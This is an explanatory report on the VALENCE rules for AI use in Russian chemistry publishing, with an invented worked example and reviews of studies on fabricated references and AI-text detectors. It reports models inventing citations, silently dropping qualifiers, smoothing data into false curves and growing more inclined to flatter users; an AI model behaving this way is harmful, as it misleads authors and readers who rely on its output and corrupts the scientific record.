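Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026) gave the same explanation that Ananikov would give later that year. The article reports on a study by He and Bu, who are more cautious. They suggest that authors may worry about what editors and reviewers will think, but they did not ask any authors. They also mention that many authors do not know the rules or cannot tell which uses the rules cover. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (2026), an opinion paper by the Japanese obstetrician Matsubara, describes both problems. Journals do not explain how they will treat a disclosure, so an author may fear that an editor will rate a polished manuscript lower after learning that AI was used to polish it. Many journals also require disclosure for "editing" but not for checking grammar, although the boundary between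 the two is unclear.

Many authors may think language help is not worth mentioning. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and translating a paper 3.31, but editing for readability scored below 2.5. The respondents were volunteers from one field, so the exact scores matter less than the order. An earlier survey of 777 researchers, which Mohapatra and Pruthi cite, also suggested that people do not disclose AI use because they consider AI normal and their own use appropriate. People who think this way are not hiding anything, and a clear rule would help them more than reassurance.

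Ananikov's colleagues mentioned both fear and not knowing how to describe what they had done. The evidence does not show which is more common.

### Whether disclosure costs an author anything

In most settings, people think less of those who admit to using AI. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants. According to the summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), disclosure reduced trust because it made the work seem less legitimate, whether or not participants had already suspected AI. Trust fell less among people who viewed the technology favourably. Reif, Larrick and Soll found that people also judge known AI users less competent.

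None of these experiments had scientists judge papers, and the study that came closest had a different result. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed machine learning experts three versions of a research abstract: one written by people, one written by a model, and one written by people and edited by a model. Some readers knew which was which and others had to guess. Those who knew rated all three versions higher, and they chose the edited version most often. Not knowing seems to have made readers speculate about where the text came from instead of judging it. Machine learning experts are unusually comfortable with AI, so other scientists might respond differently.

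The evidence from real peer review concerns AI text, not disclosure. Evanko and Di Natale reported that the cancer journals rejected a larger share of the flagged manuscripts than of the others before review, wherever the authors worked. The editors may have disliked the style, or authors with weaker papers may have relied more on AI, and the data are not enough to tell which. Sharma, Joachims and Dean found that reviewers gave weak papers lower ratings if they contained detectable AI text, but did not do the same to strong papers.

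*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a disclosure statement. The researchers took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, replaced only the section on AI use with one of nine statements, and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI systems. To limit the cost, two of the systems reviewed the papers under only four of the statements. Compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI, statements that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research made no significant difference to the ratings of any system that saw them. The average changes ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points on a ten-point scale. When the statement described an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, three of the six systems gave significantly lower ratings, by up to 0.48 points. All six gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done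 everything.

Leysen and colleagues used only one wording for each level of AI use, and an AI reviewer may not react as a person would. They knew of no study that had tested whether a disclosure statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating, which is the question Ananikov's colleagues would most like answered. For now, an author probably risks little by disclosing translation or editing, and more by disclosing that an agent did the research.

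A Russian author who discloses translation reveals to reviewers that they are not a native speaker of English, and reviewers may be prejudiced against non-native speakers. Mohapatra and Pruthi therefore suggest that conferences hide disclosures of language help until the review is over. Only 1.6% of the ICLR disclosures mentioned translation.

### The Russian evidence

Russia is not among the 20 countries for which Holzwarth and colleagues give separate estimates. It falls within the non-English-speaking group, which averages 72%, but estimates in that group range from 33% for France to 85% for South Korea, so the average is a poor guide to any one country. The Higher School of Economics surveyed the managers of research organisations and did not ask researchers about their own use of AI.

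Abramova (2025), in *Инструменты искусственного интеллекта для научных целей* ("AI tools for science"), did ask users, but they were humanities students taking part in a teaching experiment at Petrozavodsk State University. Among undergraduates, 78.3% used AI to write conclusions, 73.9% to structure information, 60.9% for literature reviews and 52.2% to generate ideas. Master's and doctoral students used it mainly to format articles and reference lists (73.9%), and were more critical of the tools. Each percentage matches a whole number of people out of 23, so each group may have had only 23 students. The chemists would object to the undergraduates' most common use, since VALENCE leaves conclusions to people.

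The most detailed look inside Russian laboratories is *Факторы интеграции искусственного интеллекта в исследование* ("Factors in the integration of AI into research"), by Sazonov, Popova and Matsepuro (2026) of Tomsk State University. They interviewed members of four research groups in physics, history and medicine at Siberian institutions about AI as a research method. The groups adopted AI when their usual methods could no longer cope with the data, and they succeeded if they could find programmers to work with and kept talking to them. The study shows how adoption can happen, but four groups are too few to show how common it is, and the study does not measure how many researchers write their articles with AI.

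Ananikov's description of his colleagues thus remains the best available evidence on whether Russian chemists use AI to write and whether they say so. It fits what researchers have found abroad, but he was describing people he knew, and those who confide in the head of a laboratory about AI may not be typical. An anonymous survey could show whether chemists use AI on their manuscripts and whether they tell the journal, but nobody seems to have published one.

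## The seven rules, one by one

Each of the seven rules is an English word or short phrase with a brief explanation, and the press accounts largely agree about them. Larina gives the fullest account and goes through the rules in order. Rossiyskaya Gazeta condensed them into one sentence, and Ananikov explained several of them to Vedeneeva in his own words. The accounts differ on how much AI use an author has to disclose and whether AI may analyse data.

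An invented example makes the rules easier to understand. Sorokina, a chemist, and two colleagues have written an article in Russian about a new catalyst for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen in acid, where cheap catalysts usually dissolve within hours. They did the experiments, analysed the data and drew the conclusions without AI. Sorokina then gives the manuscript to a DeepSeek model that her institute runs on its own server, with no connection to the web. She asks it to translate the article into English, cut the introduction from 900 words to 500 and suggest ten references.

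### Verify

The author has to check all facts, references and conclusions. Sorokina first compares the translation with the Russian, sentence by sentence. She tested her catalyst in хлорная кислота, which is perchloric acid, HClO₄. The model has written "chloric acid", which looks like the literal equivalent but is a different compound, HClO₃. A good model would usually get this right, which makes the occasional error harder to catch, because a reader who has seen forty correct terms stops checking. She also has to check the numbers, because Russian uses a decimal comma. The "1,250 mg" in her draft means one and a quarter milligrams, but an English reader would take it for more than a gram.

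The shortened introduction contains a less obvious error. Sorokina had written that cheap catalysts dissolve within hours in acid. The model dropped "in acid", which made the sentence false, since nickel electrodes can last for years in alkaline solution. The new sentence is still good English, so only someone who knows the field or has the original would notice the error.

Then she checks the ten references, and three of them fail. One article does not exist, and the link the model supplied opens a paper about batteries. Another is real, but its catalyst was tested in alkaline solution, so it can't support a claim about acid. The publisher has retracted the third. If Sorokina had left any of these in, she would have broken the rule, even though she meant no harm and believed the model.

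Press accounts of the rule do not explain how thorough the check must be. The abstract of a cited article may leave out the conditions under which a result holds, so it seems reasonable to expect an author to read at least the part of the article she relies on.

Checking the model's text also does not reveal omissions. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that AI output can be "incorrect, incomplete, or biased", and incompleteness is the hardest of these to find by checking. Sorokina could confirm all ten references and still miss the most important article on her subject because the model omitted it, so she also needs to search the literature herself.

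### Acknowledge

Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that authors have a duty to disclose substantial use of AI. Ananikov, one of the signatories, told Vedeneeva that authors should be open about it if AI substantially helped to create, translate, edit, structure or analyse the text. In Larina's version, which has no threshold, authors openly state where exactly they used AI tools. The threshold is probably part of the rule, since Ananikov used the word himself, but none of the three accounts defines "substantial". An author who has AI translate a whole article should disclose it, but presumably need not mention that Word corrected a typing error.

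Some journals set no threshold. Fundamental Research, for example, requires authors to disclose any use of AI. This is clearer in theory, but taken literally it covers asking a chatbot for a synonym, which few authors are likely to disclose.

The type of tool is a poor guide to what researchers should disclose. Gorbunova's remark to Kommersant about built-in translators might suggest that such familiar tools need no mention, but Ananikov's own example of a disclosure includes translation, and a browser's translate button can make the same mistake as a chatbot in the same paragraph. The amount of text changed is a better guide but still unreliable, because a model can overstate a finding by changing one word in the conclusion, such as "suggests" to "demonstrates".

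The most useful test for disclosure is probably whether a mistake by the AI could have changed what the article claims. A mistake in correcting spelling seldom could, while a mistake in translating a whole article could do so in any sentence. Polishing a paragraph falls in between, depending on whether it describes the history of the field or the main result. An author who is unsure can disclose, since admitting to language help seems to carry little risk.

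All three of Sorokina's uses are substantial by this test. The translation affects the entire article. When the model shortened the introduction, it selected which 400 words to cut. The references are a less clear case, because Ananikov spoke of help with the text and the model only proposed a list. She should still disclose that use, because readers use references to see what the claims are based on, and his example also covers work on the literature.

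According to Ananikov, the proposed statement names the tool, the task and, where necessary, the section of the article. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that it also includes a confirmation that people checked, edited and approved the whole text. IPSA's *Journal Guidelines on Generative AI Usage for Submitted Manuscripts*, written for political scientists, ask for much the same things, so the chemists' template is conventional.

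In Ananikov's example, the authors state that they used a DeepSeek model for the initial organisation of the literature review, for stylistic editing and for translation, and that they checked the result afterwards. The example leaves a space in brackets for the version or date, which is useful because companies update their models and the same name may refer to a different system a few months later. The word "initial" implies that the authors settled the final structure themselves.

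The example is less informative about the literature review. "Organisation" could mean that the authors read forty articles and asked the model to group them by theme, or that they asked the model which articles were important, in which case it influenced what the survey covers. In a research article the literature review may be a few paragraphs, but in Uspekhi Khimii it is usually the whole article. Adding, for instance, that the authors chose and read the sources themselves would resolve the ambiguity. The example also mentions only checking, so an author who copied it would leave out the confirmation that people edited and approved the text.

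*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), an article on AI in scholarship, has its own statement, which is much more specific about the work. The author used AI to edit language, support translation, find counterarguments and unstated assumptions, and test whether the argument held together. They then verified the factual claims and citations and revised the final wording. But the statement refers only to "generative models" without naming any, so it would not meet the first point of the chemists' template.

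### Limit

AI may do only tasks that are suitable for it. The accounts together give the following picture.

| Task | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Permitted | Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Larina, Vedeneeva |
| Editing and improving style | Permitted | Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Larina, Vedeneeva |
| Structuring the text | Permitted | Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Vedeneeva |
| Improving "technical parameters" | Permitted | Larina |
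| Analysing primary data | Permitted | Larina |
| Interpreting data and drawing conclusions | The researcher decides and checks | Vedeneeva |
| Inventing results | Forbidden | Vedeneeva |
| Creating an appearance of new knowledge | Forbidden | Vedeneeva |
| Replacing the author's scientific judgement | Forbidden | Vedeneeva |

"Technical parameters" probably means formatting, which is what Kalmykov uses AI for in his reports. Rossiyskaya Gazeta also mentions "other auxiliary tasks", so the list is not exhaustive.

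Sorokina's translation is on the list, and shortening an introduction is editing. Suggesting references is an auxiliary task as long as she decides which articles to cite. If she had pasted all ten of the model's suggestions into the manuscript without reading them, its suggestions would have replaced her judgement about which earlier work matters.

It is unclear whether data analysis belongs on the list. Only Larina includes it, while Ananikov spoke of AI analysing text. His other remarks suggest a way to reconcile the accounts: AI may process data, but if its answer affects the interpretation or conclusions, the researcher must check it and decide. However, processing can turn into interpretation without anyone noticing.

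Mass spectrometry shows how this happens. The instrument gives molecules an electric charge, breaks many of them into fragments and sorts the pieces by mass, producing a row of peaks. Few chemists would object to a program subtracting the background and listing the peaks. The program can then calculate which chemical formulas fit the mass of the intact molecule, but different structures can share a formula. Ethanol and dimethyl ether, for example, are both C₂H₆O and have the same mass, though their fragments tell them apart. With larger molecules, several structures may fit the fragments about equally well, and a chemist chooses between them using knowledge of what went into the flask. Interpretation begins, at the latest, when someone has to choose between answers that the data allow.

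Chemists will soon face this in practice. *В России разрабатывают ИИ-помощника химика* ("Russia is developing an AI assistant for chemists"; CNews, 2026) described a system that would analyse experimental mass spectra and form hypotheses about the structure of compounds, so the same program would do work on both sides of the line. A chemist could treat the proposed structure as a suggestion and test it by another method, which is compatible with what Ananikov said, but copying it straight into the article would leave the decision to the program.

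Even using AI to clean data can distort them. *AI时代，我们需要什么样的学术规范* ("What academic norms do we need in the age of AI?"; Cui, Chen and Wang, 2026) contains accounts by five Chinese researchers. One of them, Liu Xiaoming of Xi'an Jiaotong University, reviewed a paper on city traffic with curves as smooth as a textbook example. Real traffic data are never so smooth, because sensors fail and the weather changes. Liu asked the authors how often they had taken measurements and how they had handled missing values, but got no direct answer. Liu says it is now more common to see real data "reconstructed" by AI, which removes noise, fills gaps and smooths jumps until each point looks plausible but the data as a whole no longer reflect what happened.

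Sorokina could have made the same mistake. Suppose the current through her catalyst dropped briefly in the twenty-second hour of a forty-hour test, perhaps because a gas bubble covered the electrode or part of the catalyst came loose. If she had asked a model to tidy the graph and it had removed the drop, she would have published an invented result without typing a false number, and readers would have lost a clue about how durable the catalyst is.

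It is less clear whether AI may suggest ideas. Cao Shuiyan, a physicist at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, told Cui and colleagues that a model can list five or six research ideas in seconds. On closer study, some rest on unrealistic material properties or would produce a signal too weak to measure, and others resemble work someone has recently done. Cao therefore cares more about who made the key scientific judgements than about who had the idea first. On that view, a chemist who tests a model's suggestion in the laboratory produces real knowledge. Publishing the untested suggestion as a discovery would create the appearance of new knowledge, which the signatories forbid.

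Other institutions permit different uses of AI. A journal on a Thai platform has an *Ethical policy for the use of large language models* (2026) that permits AI only for improving wording and checking grammar, and forbids using it to analyse data or summarise studies. The journal probably wouldn't accept Sorokina's translated article. Samara State Technical University, in *Эффективно, конструктивно и допустимо* ("Effective, constructive and permissible"), accepts AI for finding and summarising literature and for speeding up the analysis of numerical data. If Larina's account is right, VALENCE is closer to Samara's list.

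### Edit

Authors have to edit an AI-generated draft, and a person remains responsible for the opinions, arguments and data in it. Some failures to edit are obvious. Chalhoub (2025), in *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing*, recalls a paper in the journal Surfaces and Interfaces whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Another, in Radiology Case Reports, contained a chatbot's apology for having no access to patient data. Both appeared in March 2024. The first has since been retracted, and the second is no longer in the journal. Anyone who read the texts carefully before publication would have deleted those sentences.

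Deleting such leftovers is only a small part of editing. A text can be accurate and still fail to make the author's argument. Sorokina's original introduction described a rival group's catalyst that lasted longer than hers but cost far more. The shortened version leaves out the rival catalyst and ends by calling hers promising. She would find no false statement in it, but a reader would get the wrong idea of how the two catalysts compare. She puts the comparison back and cuts a paragraph of general remarks about hydrogen instead.

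The author has to judge how much to change. A translated sentence that is correct and clear doesn't need rewording just to prove that somebody edited it. The rule makes more sense as a duty to consider every sentence and change those that need it. An editor cannot easily tell from a finished manuscript whether the author did this, unless they missed something obvious.

The rule also implies that AI may write a first draft. Larina refers to a "generated draft", and Ananikov included help with creating text among the uses to disclose. This would make VALENCE more permissive than some other rules. Fundamental Research prohibits generating text. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced recommendations for scientists on 22 October 2026. According to the newspaper Zakon i Biznes, they allow AI to edit and translate an author's finished text and to structure the researcher's own ideas.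 Sorokina wrote her article before she opened the chatbot, so she is safe under either approach. A colleague who had a model draft the discussion section from a list of results might comply with VALENCE after thorough editing, but would have to make sure that the interpretation was not the model's.

### No AI authorship

Sorokina lists three authors, all human. The rule against naming AI as an author is the easiest of the seven to check, because authors' names appear under the title. Ananikov told Vedeneeva that people often ask journal editors whether to name AI as an author or co-author, and that the generally accepted answer at present is no. He was willing to call AI a "digital co-expert", as long as everyone understands that it does not make scientific decisions for people. The phrase is a little unfortunate, because in most laboratories an expert who contributed to a study would expect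 to be an author.

Under this heading, Larina reports a second prohibition, which bars authors from citing generated content as a scientific statement. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* similarly tells authors not to cite AI as an author. If Sorokina asks the model why cheap catalysts dissolve in acid and gets an excellent explanation, she can't cite the conversation as evidence. She has to find an article that reports measurements of the effect or, if she finds none, treat the explanation as a hypothesis. A researcher who studies chatbots may quote their answers, because the answers are the object of study.

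Excluding AI from the author list does not ensure that every person listed qualifies as an author. On its *Author responsibilities* page, the Royal Society of Chemistry reserves the right to ask for evidence of an author's contribution. Sorokina and her colleagues could produce laboratory notebooks and the Russian draft, while someone who had only typed requests to a model would have much less to show.

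### Cite and protect

This rule combines two duties that can conflict. The first is to use original sources and reliable services. Of the seven references that passed Sorokina's checks, one is a review article that repeats another group's measurement. She finds the original through the review and cites it instead, which leaves six of the model's ten suggestions. The change credits the people who did the experiment and protects her from any copying error in the review.

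The second duty is to respect other people's rights and protect confidential material. Larina mentions copyright, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta mentions rights and confidentiality. A chemist who uploads a subscription article to a chatbot for a summary may be breaking the publisher's terms. Uploading an unpublished manuscript sends new results to an outside company, and perhaps data that belong to a colleague or an industrial partner. If the institute plans to apply for a patent, its lawyers will want to know before the upload, since an invention normally has to be new when the application is filed.

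Fundamental Research forbids authors to upload manuscripts or unpublished data to public AI services. It also allows AI translation, so authors who use it need a service that is not public. DeepSeek, for example, has an online chatbot that anyone can use, which sends text to the company's servers. But the company also releases models that an institute can download and run on its own computers. Ananikov's sample disclosure would be worded the same in both cases.

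Sorokina kept the manuscript inside the building by using her institute's server, but the model there could not search the web, which makes invented references more likely. It might have been better to translate on the institute's server and search for literature with an online tool, giving it the general subject but none of the results, though she would then have had to disclose both tools.

A breach of confidentiality cannot be detected from the published article, so the rule depends almost entirely on the author's caution and on whether the institute provides a safe alternative. The rule also leaves some judgement to the author, because a sentence from the introduction may reveal nothing, but even a single line from a table of results may reveal the whole discovery.

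### Ensure standards

The finished work must meet scientific standards, which Larina lists as accuracy, clarity, originality, reproducible experiments, reliable data and ethical conduct. Rossiyskaya Gazeta adds the journal's own standards. Most of these long predate language models, and under this rule they still apply in full when AI is used. The rule also covers failures that the other six do not.

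Duplicate publication is one of them. Suppose Sorokina had already published the article in a Russian journal and now sent the translation to an English one as new work. Even if she had verified every fact, disclosed the AI translation and cited every other source correctly, the article would not be original. Machine translation has made this much easier. A journal can legitimately publish a translation if readers know it is a translation, as with the English edition of Uspekhi Khimii.

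The reproducibility rule leaves more to judgement. Another chemist must be able to repeat Sorokina's experiment, so her article has to state the acid, its concentration and the amount of catalyst correctly. Her translation doesn't need to be repeatable, and the same model might word it differently the next day. But if AI had analysed the data, readers would need to know the program, its version and the settings or instructions, because a different choice might have changed the result.

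Some Russian journals also refer authors to national standards. *Using of artificial intelligence in publications*, from MSTUCA, the civil aviation university in Moscow, cites GOST R 71657-2024, on creating scientific publications, and GOST R 70949-2023, on using AI in research. Both belong to a series on AI in education. None of the three press accounts of VALENCE mentions either standard, so an author who has followed the seven rules still needs to read the journal's own page.

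Ekaterina Tikhomirova, a philosopher at the National Research Nuclear University MEPhI, told Larina that people should think less about labelling AI-generated text and more about how to check the substance and value of ideas. This is a fair criticism of any set of rules that relies heavily on disclosure, because disclosing the use of DeepSeek does not improve a dull or mistaken article. Of the VALENCE rules, the demand for originality comes closest to addressing her point, but it gives authors and editors no method for judging whether an idea is worth publishing.

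### The disclosure for the invented article

Sorokina could now write the following statement:

> The authors wrote this article in Russian. They used a DeepSeek model [version, date], running on their institute's own server, to translate it into English, shorten the introduction and suggest ten references. They checked each suggested reference and kept six. They did not use AI to obtain, analyse or interpret the data. All three authors checked, edited and approved the whole text.

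The second sentence gives the tool, the tasks and the one section the model treated differently from the rest. The last sentence is the confirmation, which has to be true of all three authors, so Sorokina's colleagues need to read the English version too, even if they already approved the Russian one. The sentences about the server, the six references and the data go beyond what the press accounts describe, but they answer questions an editor would probably ask.

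A shorter statement that the authors "used AI to improve the language" would be accurate, but it would omit that a model had suggested six of the article's sources. A reader who later found a problem with one of those sources would not know that a model had suggested it.

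## What the evidence says about keeping the rules

In the invented example, one of the ten references the model suggested to Sorokina did not exist. A real model without web access would probably have done worse.

### References that models invent

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models to give references from memory in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, then looked up the 69,557 citations in three databases. The share that Naser could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it was 28.9%, or about three of Sorokina's ten. These rates are somewhat too high because the matching was strict. A web search showed that eight of a sample of 75 citations Naser had classed as fabricated were real. Every model did worse on recent work than on classic work, and the introduction to a research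 article needs recent work most.

Newer models have not always been better. In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 only 18%. But in Naser's test Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from CITP, a Princeton research centre, compares eight generations of free ChatGPT models on legal drafting. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than earlier models did.

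Web search helps, but it did not solve the problem of invented references in 2025. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems gave as sources. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. Google's research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small link-testing program, the share of dead links in the models' answers fell below 1%.

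By the end of 2026 the newest models invented far fewer references than earlier ones. TechInsider's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026) ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more") reports a Stanford study in which they almost never cited works that don't exist. A headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) on 28 November was a little more cautious, saying that such references "may be a thing of the past". The Stanford researchers also found that models have become more inclined to agree with the user, so a chatbot's yes is weak evidence that an author's conclusions follow from her data.

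A real reference can also fail to support the claim it is cited for, like the article Sorokina found about a catalyst tested in alkaline solution. There is much less evidence on this problem. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems write 36 academic-style documents. Strict citation instructions produced more invalid references, while looser instructions produced more unsupported claims. The sample is too small to give a useful rate, but the results suggest that a model can stop inventing references and still make unsupported claims.

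### How many reach print

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in The Lancet covering 2.5 million biomedical papers. They compared each reference with the record its identifier led to, then searched for the title elsewhere. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

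Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method to check 111 million references from four collections. Some titles could not be found even before language models came into wide use, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. By August 2025, these additional untraceable references made up 0.27% of references in PubMed Central (the archive that Topaz's group also used), 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN (which hosts social science and law). The researchers estimated that there were nearly 147,000 invented references in the four collections for 2025.

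For PubMed Central, the second rate is about 20 times the first. Topaz's group checked only references with an identifier, and an invented reference may well have none. Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole increase in missing titles to AI, although other changes could have contributed. The true rate probably lies between the two. Both studies found a steep rise, but neither could yet show the effect of the newest models. Topaz told National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that a biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers published in early 2026 mostly reflect the models of 2025.

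Topaz found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers among review articles and 10.6 among other articles. This bears directly on the chemists' own journal, Uspekhi Khimii, which publishes almost nothing but reviews. Reviews' longer reference lists explain part of the gap, and Topaz added that authors rely on AI most when they have to survey a large literature.

Mikhail Shvydkoy, the Russian president's special representative for international cultural cooperation, told RIA Novosti on 12 October that non-existent books in the bibliography reveal the use of AI in research papers. Citing such a book is good evidence of AI use, but not proof. According to Practical Neurology, a medical news site, Topaz's group also listed deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made articles) as possible causes of non-existent references.

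However, Shvydkoy's test would miss nearly all AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that AI had a part in about two-thirds of biomedical papers in 2025, while the audit found a fabricated reference in 1 in 458. Even if the audit missed 19 of every 20 affected papers, more than nine in ten AI-assisted papers would contain no fabricated references. Such references will become even rarer as models improve.

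### Whether people notice

Topaz began the audit after a mistake of his own. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that chatbots invent references, had checked the citations. The journal's editor then questioned one of them, and the chatbot had added a reference to an article that did not exist. Topaz may have overlooked it, or the chatbot may have added it after he checked. The second possibility is a good reason to check the references again after the last AI edit, even if the author asked only for better style.

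Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% copied ready-formatted reference entries without checking them. Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cited non-existent works had published much less than others in the same field, and that the problem was rarer in papers with more authors. But experienced academics make such errors too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions an editorial by a higher education journal's editors in which at least nine of 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors.

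Journals also don't reliably catch what authors miss. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references with their published journal versions. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references, even after author revisions and journal review.

Invented references are also the easiest errors to find, since anyone can search for a title. An audit of references can't detect mistakes like the missing "in acid" in Sorokina's introduction. Referees may catch more of these mistakes, since they pay more attention to the chemistry than to the reference list, but they see only the English text. If the translation gives a wrong but plausible concentration, only someone with the Russian draft or the laboratory notebook can correct it.

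Software can help check references, provided a person makes the final decision. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checking tools on 104 references from three documents. Of these references, 33 were fabricated or had serious errors. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. The tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 20 sound references and missed 15 bad ones. The test was small, and some of the false alarms occurred because references are hard to extract from a PDF. Even so, an editor who rejected every manuscript with a flagged reference would reject many honest ones. It would take an author perhaps an hour to look up each flagged reference by hand.

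### How AI-text detectors work

AI-text detectors work from the wording alone. Language models favour likely tokens, so the simplest detectors run a passage through a language model and flag it if its tokens are unusually predictable. But a passage on a standard laboratory method will be predictable whoever writes it, so more refined detectors compare a passage's predictability with an expected level, for example one calculated by a second model. Other detectors are classifiers, trained on large collections of human and AI writing until they can tell the two apart in most cases.

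All of these methods measure style, and people who write in a second language often keep to common words and standard phrases. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested how this affects detection, using manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to Wordvice, an English editing company that employs one of the researchers. Because AI writing was not yet common from 2018 to 2022, they could treat any manuscript from those years that was flagged as AI-written as a false alarm.

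| Type of detector | Programs tested | Human manuscripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability alone | 4 | 99.8% to 100% |
| Predictability against an expected level | 6 | Under 1% for four programs, 20% and 25% for the others |
| Trained classifier | 3 | 17%, 88% and 93% |

The best results in the table are less impressive than they look, because a program that never flagged anything would score 0%. The worst results may be partly due to default settings that do not suit academic prose. Park and colleagues tested freely available programs, and commercial detectors may do better. But the results vary so widely that an editor's report that a detector flagged a manuscript means very little unless it names the detector.

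The same study shows that style affects false alarms. After a human editor had corrected the English, one program's false alarms rose from 25% to 32%, while another's fell from 17% to 8%. A Russian chemist who pays for professional editing may therefore be more or less likely to be flagged, depending on the detector, without having used AI. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. When the researchers had AI improve the essays, the rate fell to 11.6%.

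Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that non-native writers are at a disadvantage only in texts shorter than 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). If so, a full article is safer than an abstract, which is often under 300 words. But *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of research, reports that detectors do badly when human and AI sentences alternate or when people have edited the AI's sentences, which is how authors who follow VALENCE would work. Detectors are especially likely to mistake human-written literature reviews for AI text, probably because such reviews are so formulaic.

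The same review describes detectors as easy to evade. The obvious method is to have another program paraphrase the text, which replaces some of the most likely words with less likely ones and weakens the pattern that the detector measures. Only authors who want to hide their use of AI have a reason to do this, so honest authors may make up a disproportionate share of those accused.

### What a flag would mean for an editor

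Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which AI wrote 200. Its detector catches 90% of these, or 180, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 800, or 40. This means 18% of the 220 flags are false accusations. The detector also misses 20 AI-written manuscripts. These figures change a lot with the assumptions.

| AI-written, of 1,000 | Share caught | Share of the rest wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False accusations | False accusations as a share of all flags |
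|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 5% | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 200 | 90% | 25% | 180 | 200 | 53% |
| 200 | 30% | 5% | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| 700 | 90% | 5% | 630 | 15 | 2% |

The second row uses the false-alarm rate of one of the weaker comparison programs in Park and colleagues' test, and could describe a journal whose authors mostly write in a second language. In the third row, most of the AI users have paraphrased the AI's text. In the last row, the editor has 645 flagged manuscripts and cannot investigate them all, although the figures look reassuring.

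These calculations also show why a detector's score of 98% does not mean there is a 98% chance that the author used AI. As Schnell points out, the score could refer to several things, such as the fraction of the text that resembles AI writing. The chance that a flagged author used AI depends partly on the share of submitted manuscripts that are AI-written, a figure the program doesn't have.

Even a correct flag would not show a breach of the chemists' rules, which allow AI translation and editing. Sorokina's translated article could well be flagged, and her disclosure would already have explained why. At most, a flag on an article without a disclosure gives the editor a reason to ask the author about it. A plagiarism checker can show the editor the copied passage, but a detector provides no comparable evidence, so the author has nothing specific to answer.

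### Tikhomirova's objection

Ekaterina Tikhomirova, the MEPhI philosopher who wants people to judge ideas instead of labelling text, told Larina that Russian and foreign detectors are far behind language models, which can themselves remove the marks that identify generated content. In Larina's follow-up item for RT, *Профессор Тихомирова: антиплагиат бессилен против ИИ* (2026) ("Professor Tikhomirova: plagiarism checkers are powerless against AI"), Tikhomirova added that new models come out every three months and write better each time, so soon even a literary editor will be unable to recognise their work. She thinks the makers of plagiarism checkers are trying to save their businesses and cannot succeed.

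Her main worry is falsified data. She argues that writing a clean, attractive text is no longer difficult, so clumsy language will not expose a dishonest paper. The expert who reads it has to be able to suspect that the data are false.

Tikhomirova is largely right about detectors, although some rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. She is also right that false data are the greater danger, because an invented measurement can waste months of another laboratory's work, while an undisclosed translation usually harms nobody. The reviewer who questioned the suspiciously smooth traffic curves did what she recommends.

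But her alternative requires a lot from reviewers, most of whom are unpaid and spend a few hours on a manuscript. They already let through fake references that a simple search would expose. Judging the idea is also not enough, because an excellent idea can come with invented data, and chemists usually need the data to tell whether the idea works. Asking for raw data, such as the instrument's original files, would help more, though someone determined to cheat might fabricate those too.

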